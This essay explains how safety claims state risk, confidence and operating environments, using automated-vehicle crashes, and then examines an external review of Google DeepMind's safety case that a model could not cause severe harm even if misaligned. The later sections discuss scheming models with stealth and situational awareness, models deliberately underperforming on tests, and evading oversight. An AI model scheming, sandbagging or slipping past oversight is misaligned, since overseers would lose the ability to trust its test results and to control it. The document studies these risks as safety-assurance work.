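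A number helps most when readers can trace it to data or a published limit, and when a different value would lead to a different decision. Readers can't trace RobotCorp's target to either. If the evidence supports only an order of magnitude, the author should write "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000" and explain the range. Writing "very low" instead would hide the uncertainty and make the claim harder to challenge.

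Numbers also help expose disagreement. Two managers can both approve a "low" risk when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in a million. If they write down their figures, they will discover this before the launch.

### A probability inside the claim and confidence in the claim

Another defeater on RobotCorp's list is that nobody has assessed confidence in the target. As with the insulin pump, the limit and the confidence that the system meets it are separate probabilities. In the claim "We are 90% sure that the chance of harm is below one in 10,000", the limit is one in 10,000 and the confidence is 90%.

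Leaving out the second probability can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the risk is at the target of one in 10,000, and thinks that otherwise it is one in 100. The overall chance of harm is:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

This is about 11 times the target, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. Cutting the target to one in 100,000 would barely change the total unless the assessor also became more confident.

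Bloomfield and Rushby warn against a similar confusion between being 99.9% confident that a system has no critical faults and having a system that is 99.9% reliable. A system that fails once in every 1,000 demands is 99.9% reliable, but it certainly has a fault. To connect the two ideas, they use this formula:

Probability of failure on demand = (1 − confidence that there are no critical faults) × probability of failure if there are

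If an assessor is 99.9% confident that a system has no faults, and a faulty version would fail once in 100 demands, the probability of failure on a given demand is one in 100,000. At 90% confidence, it is one in 1,000. An assessor who was certain that the system had faults would need it to fail only once in 1,000 demands to reach that second figure, and supporting that failure rate takes about ten times as many tests as supporting a rate of one in 100.

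Confidence in the absence of faults also has an advantage over long periods. If *c* is that confidence and *q* is the chance that a faulty system fails on each demand, the probability of surviving *n* independent demands is:

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

Only the second term shrinks as demands accumulate. If a regulator is 90% confident that an aircraft type has no critical fault, the chance that the type never suffers a catastrophic failure from such a fault stays above 90%, however many flights it makes. But a regulator who approves ten types on this basis should expect about one to have a critical fault.

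Regulators can't wait for millions of test flights before approving an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that they initially need only enough confidence for the first few months, while the fleet is small. If no failures occur, that record supports confidence in the next few months with a larger fleet. They add that this depends on a safety culture in which people report and investigate every incident promptly. The Boeing 737 MAX had two fatal crashes caused by a design fault, and they conclude that the manufacturer did not follow established safety requirements and that the regulator's oversight was weak.

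## How is the operating environment defined?

A limit on risk applies only in the conditions for which somebody has justified it. Adelard's sample claim that System X is adequately safe "during the shut down phase of operation" states only one condition. If System X controls a chemical plant, other claims have to cover the remaining phases and the transitions between them. These transitions are easy to overlook when separate teams write a claim for each phase. The shutdown team may assume that the plant was running normally beforehand, but operators often shut a plant down because something has already gone wrong.

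Even if the author defined when shutdown begins and ends, a reviewer would not know who operates the plant, which other equipment can send it commands, or whether staff may open valves by hand. To define an operating environment, an author needs to state the physical conditions, the users and other people nearby, the connected systems and the permitted tasks. They also need to state how anyone will notice that one of these limits no longer holds, and what the system does then.

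The definition should cover detection and response because conditions change while a system is running. The guidance in the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* requires the developer of an automated vehicle to show that the vehicle operates safely in the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can do this by handing control to a human driver or reaching a "minimum risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. A developer who can't show that the vehicle is safe enough in the defined conditions may have to restrict them further.

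### Operational design domains

Engineers call the defined operating environment of an automated vehicle its operational design domain (ODD). The standard definition is in SAE J3016, SAE International's classification of driving automation levels. As BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes it, the ODD is the set of conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

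A level 5 vehicle has an unlimited ODD, according to the summary of ISO 34503 in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. An unlimited ODD still defines the operating environment, and it is very demanding because the developer's claim has to hold on every road and in all weather.

The words "designed to function" are ambiguous in a way that matters for a safety case. Suppose a car's designers never thought about horses. Someone could argue that a road with a horse on it is outside the ODD because nobody designed the car for it, or that the road is inside the ODD because it meets every listed condition, so the car has a defect. If the first argument were accepted, almost no accident could refute the safety claim, because the developer could place each new kind of accident outside the ODD after it happened.

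Authors can define the operating environment by describing what is in it, in terms that people who don't know the design can check. Philip Koopman, the principal technical author of the safety standard UL 4600, points out in Urgent Communications' *ODD collaboration needed for autonomous-vehicle safety* that city officials care about snow but don't know whether it affects the car.

An operator can also exclude only conditions it can avoid. It can exclude snow by keeping its vehicles in the garage when it snows, but it has no such control over where people step into the road. "Pedestrians cross only at crossings" is therefore an assumption about other people's behaviour, and it needs evidence like any other claim.

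UL 4600 sets criteria for judging an autonomous product's safety case but does not prescribe a design process. Each clause states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements" that the team has to consider. The publisher, Underwriters Laboratories, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects teams to add prompts relevant to their vehicle and its ODD. For example, a team whose route crosses a railway should add trains. The ODD therefore helps determine which hazards a reviewer should expect to find in the safety case.

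Following the standard doesn't guarantee that the ODD will appear in the top-level claim. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Uber's head of safety for automated driving gave the company's claim as "our vehicles are sufficiently safe to be on public roads". Longer lists of prompts don't guarantee completeness either. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik list factors for developers to consider and warn that any such list is unlikely to be complete.

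### A driverless shuttle, before and after

Suppose an operator wants to run the driverless shuttle from the earlier example between a railway station and a hospital. Its claim is still:

"The shuttle causes fewer than one injury per million hours of service."

From this, a reviewer can't tell whether tests in a dry car park are relevant evidence. The operator then defines the environment, with these invented details:

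| Part of the environment | Definition |
|---|---|
| Physical conditions | The mapped 3 km route, in daylight, without snow or ice, at up to 15 mph, when the sensors can detect a child at least 20 metres away |
| Users and other people | Up to eight seated passengers; pedestrians of any age, who may cross anywhere; cyclists; drivers who break the rules as often as they do on this route now |
| Connected systems | Traffic signals, satellite positioning, and a control room with one supervisor for every five shuttles |
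| Permitted tasks | Carrying passengers between four stops, with no detours off the map |
| Detection of limits | The shuttle measures its sensor range continuously, and the supervisor checks for ice before each trip |
| Response outside the limits | The shuttle stops and alerts the supervisor; after a collision, it stays still until the supervisor confirms that nobody is under it or against it |

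The 20-metre figure comes from the stopping distance. A vehicle moving at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before it brakes and a deceleration *a*, stops in a distance of:

*vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 15 mph (6.7 metres per second), with a half-second delay and gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared on a wet road, the shuttle needs about 15 metres to stop. At 25 mph it would need about 37. If the operator raised the speed limit without changing the sensor limit, the shuttle could meet every condition in the table and still be unable to stop in time.

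The revised claim is:

"The shuttle causes fewer than one injury per million hours of service in the defined environment and during any time outside it before the shuttle stops."

The middle clause is there because the shuttle may not notice that it has left the environment. Suppose it causes 0.5 injuries per million hours within its limits and 200 in thick fog, and that it runs in undetected fog for 1% of its hours. The overall rate is:

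0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 200 ≈ 2.5 injuries per million hours

Without the middle clause, the operator's claim would be true even though the people along the route faced two and a half times the stated limit.

The environment can also change slowly, for instance if a school opens beside the route. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) separates approval of a vehicle type from approval of its deployment in a particular environment, and recommends collecting data while the vehicle is in service to check the assumptions in the safety case. With separate approvals, the new school would mean reassessing the deployment but not everything about the vehicle.

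### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at a point with no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

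Uber had defined parts of the environment carefully. The automated driving system would start only on mapped routes, which the NTSB treats as the system's geographical ODD. Uber also limited tests to 45 mph, kept the cars off highways, and excluded heavy rain and snow, but it allowed tests at night. The car was within all these limits, since it was on a mapped route at just under 45 mph, on a dry road with street lighting.

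None of them concerned pedestrians. The software could recognise pedestrians, but by default it predicted that they would cross a road only near a crosswalk. It could also predict a crossing from a person's movement, provided that it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. In Tempe it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movement, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane.

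The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and relied on the human operator in the driver's seat, who had been streaming a television show on a phone.

Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered the situation. At the NTSB's request, the city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 500 feet of the road, although an event nearby probably raised the number. The NTSB concluded that such crossings "should be an anticipated safety risk" when companies test in cities.

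The car, then, had not left its environment as far as roads and pedestrians were concerned. The definition omitted people on foot, but the more serious error was in the software's model of how they behave. An earlier NTSB report, quoted in Fortune (2019), found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Adding "pedestrians may cross anywhere" to the ODD would have given a reviewer a reason to ask for tests in which people did so, although it would not have stopped the car.

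The test did leave its intended conditions in one respect, because it depended on an attentive operator and the operator was distracted. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. A camera recorded the operator, but nobody was watching at the time, and Uber rarely checked operators' behaviour afterwards. After the crash, Uber added a second operator and began monitoring attentiveness in real time. It also changed the software to keep an object's movement history when the object's classification changes.

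### San Francisco, 2023: a manoeuvre after the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove forward again with her underneath. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, wrote the most detailed technical account, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and released with some passages blacked out. Exponent relied on information from Cruise, so its report is less independent than the NTSB's.

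Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, focuses more on what the taxi could have done. Nearly five seconds before it hit the woman, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would enter its own path. It could also have stopped in time if it had braked the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, but it began to brake about half a second after she landed.

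The human comparison is much less favourable to Cruise after the impact. The software chose its response based partly on where the car had been hit. Most of the woman's body was too close to the car for its laser sensors to detect, and the software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The taxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but it was designed to pull over out of traffic after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from registering this.

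The taxi moved off less than a tenth of a second after stopping. It dragged the woman about 20 feet and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped when a mismatch in wheel rotation triggered a fault response, and Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

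Cruise had designed the pullover to reach a "minimal risk condition", the kind of safe state that York's guidance asks for. Koopman points out that in SAE J3016 this term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the risk need not be minimal. A claim that the taxi always reaches a minimal risk condition after a collision could therefore be true even if the taxi drags someone to the kerb. To exclude this, the claim has to cover the manoeuvre as well as the state in which it ends.

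Cruise had given the taxi a procedure for use after collisions, so the moments after a collision were part of its operating environment. Some Cruise employees thought it unreasonable to expect the taxi to track the pedestrian in such a situation, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". On their view, the taxi had left the environment for which Cruise designed it. After the collision, the taxi's model wrongly placed the pedestrian at the taxi's side and misplaced the edge of the lane. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, so a claim that every component worked as designed would not have revealed the problem.

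A rare event can still be part of the operating environment. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 driving systems, estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 taxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would have between one such collision every two years and nearly five a year. Cruise changed the software so that the taxi would have stayed still in this case. Koopman recommends more generally that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath.

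### Can a general-purpose AI model have a defined environment?

A company that sells access to a general-purpose AI model may not know whether a customer will use it to summarise letters, write control software or answer medical questions. Customers also give the model new tools, such as email, web browsers and databases. If a customer can switch each of 20 tools on or off, there are more than a million combinations, too many to test separately. Limits on permitted tasks are also hard to enforce, because people can disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one. Even in internal deployment, where only the developer's own staff use the model, staff may connect it to new systems every week.

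In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that developers should assure the system around the model. They say safety only makes sense together with an environment, because the environment is where the hazards are. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

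According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that did not deal with all the hazards, and none has come from a failure to check that the system met its requirements. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor. Tests of an AI model by itself can't show whether a customer has the right requirements. The comparison has a limit, though, because aviation engineers understand in detail how their software works. AI developers lack that understanding of their models, so they could fail both at setting the requirements and at checking that the system meets them.

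A system can have safeguards that a model alone does not. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defining a region of safe operation and enforcing it with a separate "guard" simple enough to assure strongly. They compare this to monitoring an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate, without a detailed model of its organs. In a hospital, a guard could block any prescription above the maximum dose, whatever model suggested it. Guards work best when checking a result is easier than producing it. A maximum dose is easy to check, but a guard for open-ended medical advice might need nearly as much medical knowledge as the model.

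Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a practical case for making claims about the model alone. The model's developer often can't know the environment or the other components that will surround the model, so the developers of each application have to analyse the hazards. But these developers usually can't inspect the model's training, and having thousands of them repeat the same tests would be wasteful. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask which general claims about a model would be most useful to application developers.

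A developer could make a claim about the worst case, which would support a claim about many environments without listing them. Nuclear engineers, for example, design for the largest credible tsunami and need no separate argument for smaller waves. Similarly, if a model can't help skilled attackers who have every relevant tool, it probably can't help less skilled attackers with fewer tools.

Bloomfield and Rushby see two difficulties with this approach. Dangers to AI applications vary in so many ways that a set of worst cases may not cover them adequately. Focusing on catastrophes can also hide minor harms that become intolerable when millions of people use the same model. For example, testing whether a model can help make a weapon provides little information about how often it gives bad legal advice. They suggest that developers also do full hazard analyses for some representative, everyday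 applications.

Worst-case claims have a further weakness when they depend on what the model is unable to do. A more capable successor, or a tool that did not exist when the developer ran the tests, may make them false. The developer then has to rely on safeguards, whose effectiveness again depends on the environment.

Developers can also make claims about general quality, for instance that they tested the model thoroughly and kept track of every version. Bloomfield and Rushby compare such qualities in software to the quality of the metal in an aircraft part, which is necessary but doesn't show that the part is the right shape.

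A general-purpose model therefore has no single defined environment unless its developer accepts the equivalent of a level 5 claim, which would have to hold for every user, tool and task. However, each application can have its own defined environment. Suppose a clinic uses a model to draft appointment letters. It allows 12 named clerks to use the model, gives the model read-only access to the calendar, and requires a clerk to approve each letter. The developer could supply a claim about how often the model reveals one patient's details in a letter to another, for a stated model version and set of tools. The clinic could use that claim in its own safety case after checking that its version and tools match. If the clinic later let the model send emails without approval, a mistake that a clerk would have caught could reach a patient, so the clinic would have to redefine the environment and reassess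 the claim.

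## What did reviewers find in Google DeepMind's safety claim?

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, inside the company. Its top-level claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y". According to the claim, this model "could not cause severe harm", "even if it was misaligned". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend, and scheming if it does so covertly.

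The argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, which is the ability to learn and use facts about its own deployment. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly in tests of both. By arguing from inability, DeepMind avoids having to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder.

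A team of six examined this case and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. Each member worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They followed Assurance 2.0, whose co-creator Robin Bloomfield was on the team. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but had little other contact with them.

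The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then compared the top-level claim with the elements that established industries expect and drew their own model of the system. Two members checked the logic, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Two others weighed the evidence. The team tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the confirmation bias of people who write their own safety cases.

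### The claim, phrase by phrase

| Wording | What a reader can't tell from it |
|---|---|
| "AI model X" | Which version, and whether the claim includes the model's tools, memory and safeguards |
| "in deployment Y" | Who uses the model, for what tasks and under what oversight |
| "could not" | Whether a small chance of harm remains |
| "severe harm" | How much harm counts |
| "even if it was misaligned" | Whether the claim covers only harm from scheming |
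| No wording | How long the claim holds |

"X" and "Y" are placeholders, although the evidence concerns particular models. A template lets a developer repeat the argument for the next model, but someone has to fill it in before anyone can check it. To fill in "X", the reviewers modeled the system as 11 components, including the safety monitors and the people who approve the language model's work. They reported that DeepMind's tests mainly examined one of these, the language model itself.

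DeepMind described "Y" only as "internal deployment". This could mean use by DeepMind's own researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. Mistakes in software on billions of phones need very different safeguards from mistakes in a research experiment. Ten days before the date on the review, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defined internal deployments as releases restricted to Google employees, and defined a high-risk kind in which employees use a model for work such as building security infrastructure. These definitions would have answered part of the reviewers' question, but Google wrote them almost a year after the safety case.

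The abstract uses the words "almost certainly incapable", while the top-level claim uses "could not". The difference matters most when the possible harm is large. Suppose "almost certainly" means 99% confidence, and that if the conclusion were wrong, the model would have a one in ten chance of causing severe harm. The overall chance of severe harm would then be one in 1,000. A manager who read only "could not" would not learn of this risk, which they might find unacceptable.

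The reviewers call "even if it was misaligned" untestable, which is a little too strong. Researchers could train a copy of the model to pursue a bad aim and see what it managed to do, though this would tell them about only one kind of misalignment. A bigger problem is that "even if" extends the claim to models that are not misaligned, so the claim, read literally, would be false if such a model caused severe harm by mistake.

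The claim has no time limit, but elsewhere in the paper Phuong and colleagues extend the conclusion to immediate successors within four months. If the four months began at publication, they ended in September 2025, seven months before the review appeared. An expiry date alone may not be enough, because the case relies on models lacking some abilities that developers are working to improve. Models are more useful when they understand their surroundings, plan well and can tell what people are thinking. The reviewers therefore want the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid, so that it could lapse before the expiry date if a model improved quickly.

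### What counts as severe harm?

Phuong and colleagues mention persuasion, self-proliferation and cyberattacks in connection with severe harm, but don't say how large a harm must be to count as severe. Another DeepMind paper with several of the same authors, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is slightly more specific. It defines severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The permanent destruction of humanity counts, but a self-driving car crash does not, because fatal crashes happen regularly. The paper leaves the cases in between to society's judgement.

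This restraint has some merit, since a developer is a poor choice to set a limit for everyone. But the reviewers argue that until society agrees on a threshold, DeepMind has to say what scale of harm its case covers. It could have chosen a working figure without claiming the authority to decide what people should tolerate.

To continue at all, the reviewers had to supply a threshold themselves. They counted harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based this on two sources:

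| Source, as the reviewers describe it | Deaths and injuries | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI | More than 50 people dead or severely injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| The UK's National Protective Security Authority | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds |

An incident that kills 60 people would be catastrophic under the first source but not the second. The reviewers used the British figure for deaths and the American one for money. Both choices are reasonable, but a team that chose differently could have reached different conclusions from the same evidence.

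The reviewers' threshold may also be lower than the one DeepMind intended. Storms and floods cause losses of more than $1 billion many times a year, so a loss of that size might not count as severe under the rule that excludes regular harms. DeepMind could then accept every fact in the review and still say that some of the incidents were too small to count.

Google's 2026 framework still gives no figure and adds a lower level for harm that is "significant but not severe". Readers now have to work out where two undefined levels begin.

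### Restrict the claim or extend the argument?

The first defeater the reviewers list is that the top-level claim is broader than the argument for it. Most of the paper concerns severe harm "via scheming", but the claim omits those two words, so it also covers harm from mistakes, from several copies of a model failing in the same way, and from people misusing the model.

DeepMind had apparently chosen the broad wording on purpose. The reviewers understood DeepMind to be assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned or scheming. That is a reason for the broad wording, but it makes the argument harder to classify. Tests of the model are the right evidence if it is safe because it lacks an ability, but if it is safe because people watch it and can stop it, DeepMind needs evidence about those people and their procedures. Some reviewers noticed this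 confusion on their first reading, but the review team did not develop the point.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that DeepMind either restrict the claim to the mechanism it argued for or add arguments for everything the current wording covers.

A restricted claim might read as follows, with invented details:

"While DeepMind's researchers use Gemini 2.5 Pro with the listed tools and oversight, it will not, by scheming, cause an incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties before September 2025."

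The words "by scheming" restrict the claim's scope to fit the argument, and the harm threshold makes the claim precise. Both changes are necessary, because "could not cause severe harm by scheming" would still leave "severe harm" undefined.

Restricting the claim is easy, but it makes the safety case less useful. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model wants to know about harm from every cause, so they would need other arguments about mistakes and misuse. Harm with mixed causes could also be missed by all of these arguments. For example, if a person with bad intentions uses a model that is itself scheming, the teams responsible for misuse and misalignment may each expect the other to deal with it.

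Extending the argument would preserve the broad claim, but would take much more work, and the additional arguments might fail. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. No test of stealth or situational awareness would reveal this danger. DeepMind can't argue from inability here either, because any model that can do useful work can also do it wrongly. It would need evidence that people check the model's work, introduce changes in stages and can reverse them. It would also need to support a side-claim that no other route to severe harm matters.

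Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment because they consider severe harm from AI mistakes much less likely. They reason that ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare, though they acknowledge that this is partly because "severe harm" is such a high bar. DeepMind could develop this reasoning into one of the missing arguments, but it would first have to decide how bad harm must be to count as severe.

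### Two software failures as counter-examples

The first branch of the argument relies on a comparison with people. Phuong and colleagues assert that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and infer that a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. They label the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, containing neither, which says that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

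Barrett and colleagues respond with two accidents:

| | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A faulty configuration update to security software | A faulty release of trading software |
| Effect | 8.5 million Windows computers disrupted | More than 4 million orders sent to the market in 45 minutes |
| Estimated loss | $2 billion or more in the UK alone | More than $460 million |
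| Above the reviewers' $1 billion threshold? | Yes | No |

Nobody at either company was hiding anything, but in each case a change with enormous consequences went through a trusted channel and ordinary controls did not stop it. If that can happen by accident, great harm does not always require stealth at the level of top humans.

Knight Capital's loss of $460 million nearly destroyed the firm, but it is less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so the example is weaker than they suggest. The CrowdStrike loss passes the threshold, though the headline figure in the article they cite is "up to £2.3bn", an upper estimate. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader's unauthorised bets cost about €4.9 billion in 2008. That loss is well above the threshold and involved deliberate deception by an employee, so it is closer to DeepMind's subject.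 But because the trader concealed the bets, the case is better evidence of how much stealth is necessary than of whether any is.

A defender of DeepMind could answer that the safety case is about deliberate harm, but this works only if DeepMind restricts its claim to scheming. Even then, the premise about humans has no such restriction, and the CrowdStrike accident contradicts it if a $2 billion loss is severe. The defender could also say that an accident at another company reveals nothing about oversight at Google. That might be right, but Phuong and colleagues don't describe "default oversight" in enough detail for anyone to compare it with CrowdStrike's. So the accidents refute the premise as written and cast doubt on the need for exceptional stealth, but they don't indicate how likely a misaligned model would be to cause such harm.

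The evidence that severe harm requires situational awareness has a similar weakness. DeepMind calls it expert consensus and cites two works. The reviewers found that one describes a model that uses situational awareness to deceive its overseers, but doesn't establish how much the model would need. The other also discusses failures that require no situational awareness, such as a model that learns the wrong goal in training. The reviewers judged that these works and the others DeepMind cites support at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

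### How much the test results support

The second branch rests on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. The reviewers judged how well the results distinguished each claim from its negation, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and sorted their judgments into five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They didn't assign numerical probabilities because these would have been subjective and the tests overlap.

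| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on those tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the situational awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

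Support is mostly moderate for claims about the tasks, but weak for the claims the safety case needs, which are about what the model could do in a real deployment. We would expect a model without these abilities to score poorly. But we would also expect poor scores if the tasks were too narrow, or if the model had the abilities but lacked persistence or skill with tools. A deployed model may also have memory and other software that the tests left out.

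The reviewers count the 11 situational awareness tasks as about three distinct tests. Nine of the tasks follow one pattern, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a job without changing a configuration file. Suppose a model that has situational awareness would still fail any one test 30% of the time. It would fail all 11 tests about once in 560,000 attempts if they were independent (0.3^11), but it would fail three independent tests about once in 37 (0.3^3). A developer who treated all 11 as independent would be far too confident in the result.

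The two reviewers who did this weighing found that it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but the ratings were not directly useful. The reviewers recommend the exercise only if time permits.

They also object to how DeepMind combines the two abilities. Its argument needs the model to lack only one, and they suspect that either ability alone might be enough in some deployments. They recommend showing that the model lacks both. This would be safer but harder to establish. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the model lacks the necessary stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two judgements are independent. Confidence that it lacks at least one is 98%:

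1 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.98

Confidence that it lacks both is only 72%:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Much of the apparent strength of DeepMind's argument therefore comes from the premise that both abilities are necessary, which the reviewers found poorly supported.

Another doubt is that a model might deliberately do badly in a test. DeepMind listed this possibility, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out. The company's reports now routinely cover the problem. For example, the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

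### Was it a deployment decision or research?

The reviewers held DeepMind's case to the standards they would expect of one that supports a decision to deploy. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way, and there is evidence both that it did and that it did not.

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document that describes the model and its safety tests, cites the safety case. That suggests the case played some part in the company's safety process. But Google released the model to the public in late March 2025 without a model card (Fortune, 2025), and DeepMind didn't publish the case until May. DeepMind may have had a draft earlier, but outsiders could not have used the case to judge the release at the time.

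Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) supports the research reading. It describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory and "illustrative only", and sets no criteria for accepting the risk. It requires safety cases only for models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) still called the approach exploratory.

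If the case was research, some of the criticisms are much weaker, because nobody expects an exploratory paper to include a full hazard log or a formal decision to accept each remaining risk. The criticism of the wording still applies, because a reader who sees "could not cause severe harm" in a published safety case cannot tell that it was meant as an illustration. The reviewers ask developers to state whether a case is meant to justify deployment, sketch a method or report exploratory research, and DeepMind could have done so in one sentence.

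The question became more important in April 2026, when Google made misalignment part of its normal process for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The process now begins when a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google "cannot rule out" its significantly undermining human control. Because uncertainty is enough to trigger an assessment, this is a more cautious starting point than a claim that the model could not cause severe harm. The model also needs only enough stealth to get around basic oversight, well below the level of the most skilled humans. The reviewers had also recommended a lower bar, but this one did not result from their recommendation, since it was already in the 2025 framework.

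DeepMind also deserves credit for making the review possible by publishing the argument as a diagram, releasing the tests and writing down many of its own doubts. It had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters the reviewers listed. It warned that its human comparison scores were few and noisy, and described some of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". The reviewers considered the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying advanced AI models. They still objected that DeepMind expected the case to hold in the near future without estimating the risk from these doubts or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

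### Limits of the review

The reviewers worked almost entirely from published documents. DeepMind may have had a precise description of the deployment, a log of hazards or detailed rules for oversight that it did not publish. The review therefore shows that the public case did not justify its conclusion, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous or that DeepMind had been careless. The same limit applies to the reviewers' three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against parts of the safety case. The review also covers only one round of argument, whereas METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.

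It is also hard to tell how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. The reviewers credit the method with revealing important concerns, but they report that many were evident on the first, unstructured reading. They had studied the method the week before, so that reading was not a fair comparison. A second team of similar experience, working without the method, would have provided one. Experience also mattered, since members who knew more about AI, testing and safety assurance found more problems at the start. For some of the six, this was their first work on safety cases.

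Some of the reviewers' judgements are inconsistent or open to challenge. In one appendix, they treat two of the five stealth tests as weak evidence for DeepMind's claim, but in another they treat the same two as weak evidence against it. They say that systems capable of severe harm typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that testing alone can't demonstrate this. That is the usual figure for aircraft, but the primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has a backup, had a target of one in 1,000. The steps the reviewers describe also don't include rerunning DeepMind's tests, although the tests were public.

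The reviewers didn't estimate their overall confidence in DeepMind's claim because they considered the case too incomplete for an estimate to mean much. They spent part of their four person-months working out what the system was, where it would operate and how much harm counted as severe. They write that closer contact with DeepMind would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information before continuing.

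## How precise are the safety claims AI developers publish?

Google DeepMind claimed that a model "could not cause severe harm" without specifying the model, the deployment or the amount of harm. Other leading developers specify more but still tend to leave out how likely a catastrophe is.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most detailed arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models "low" as of 15 July.

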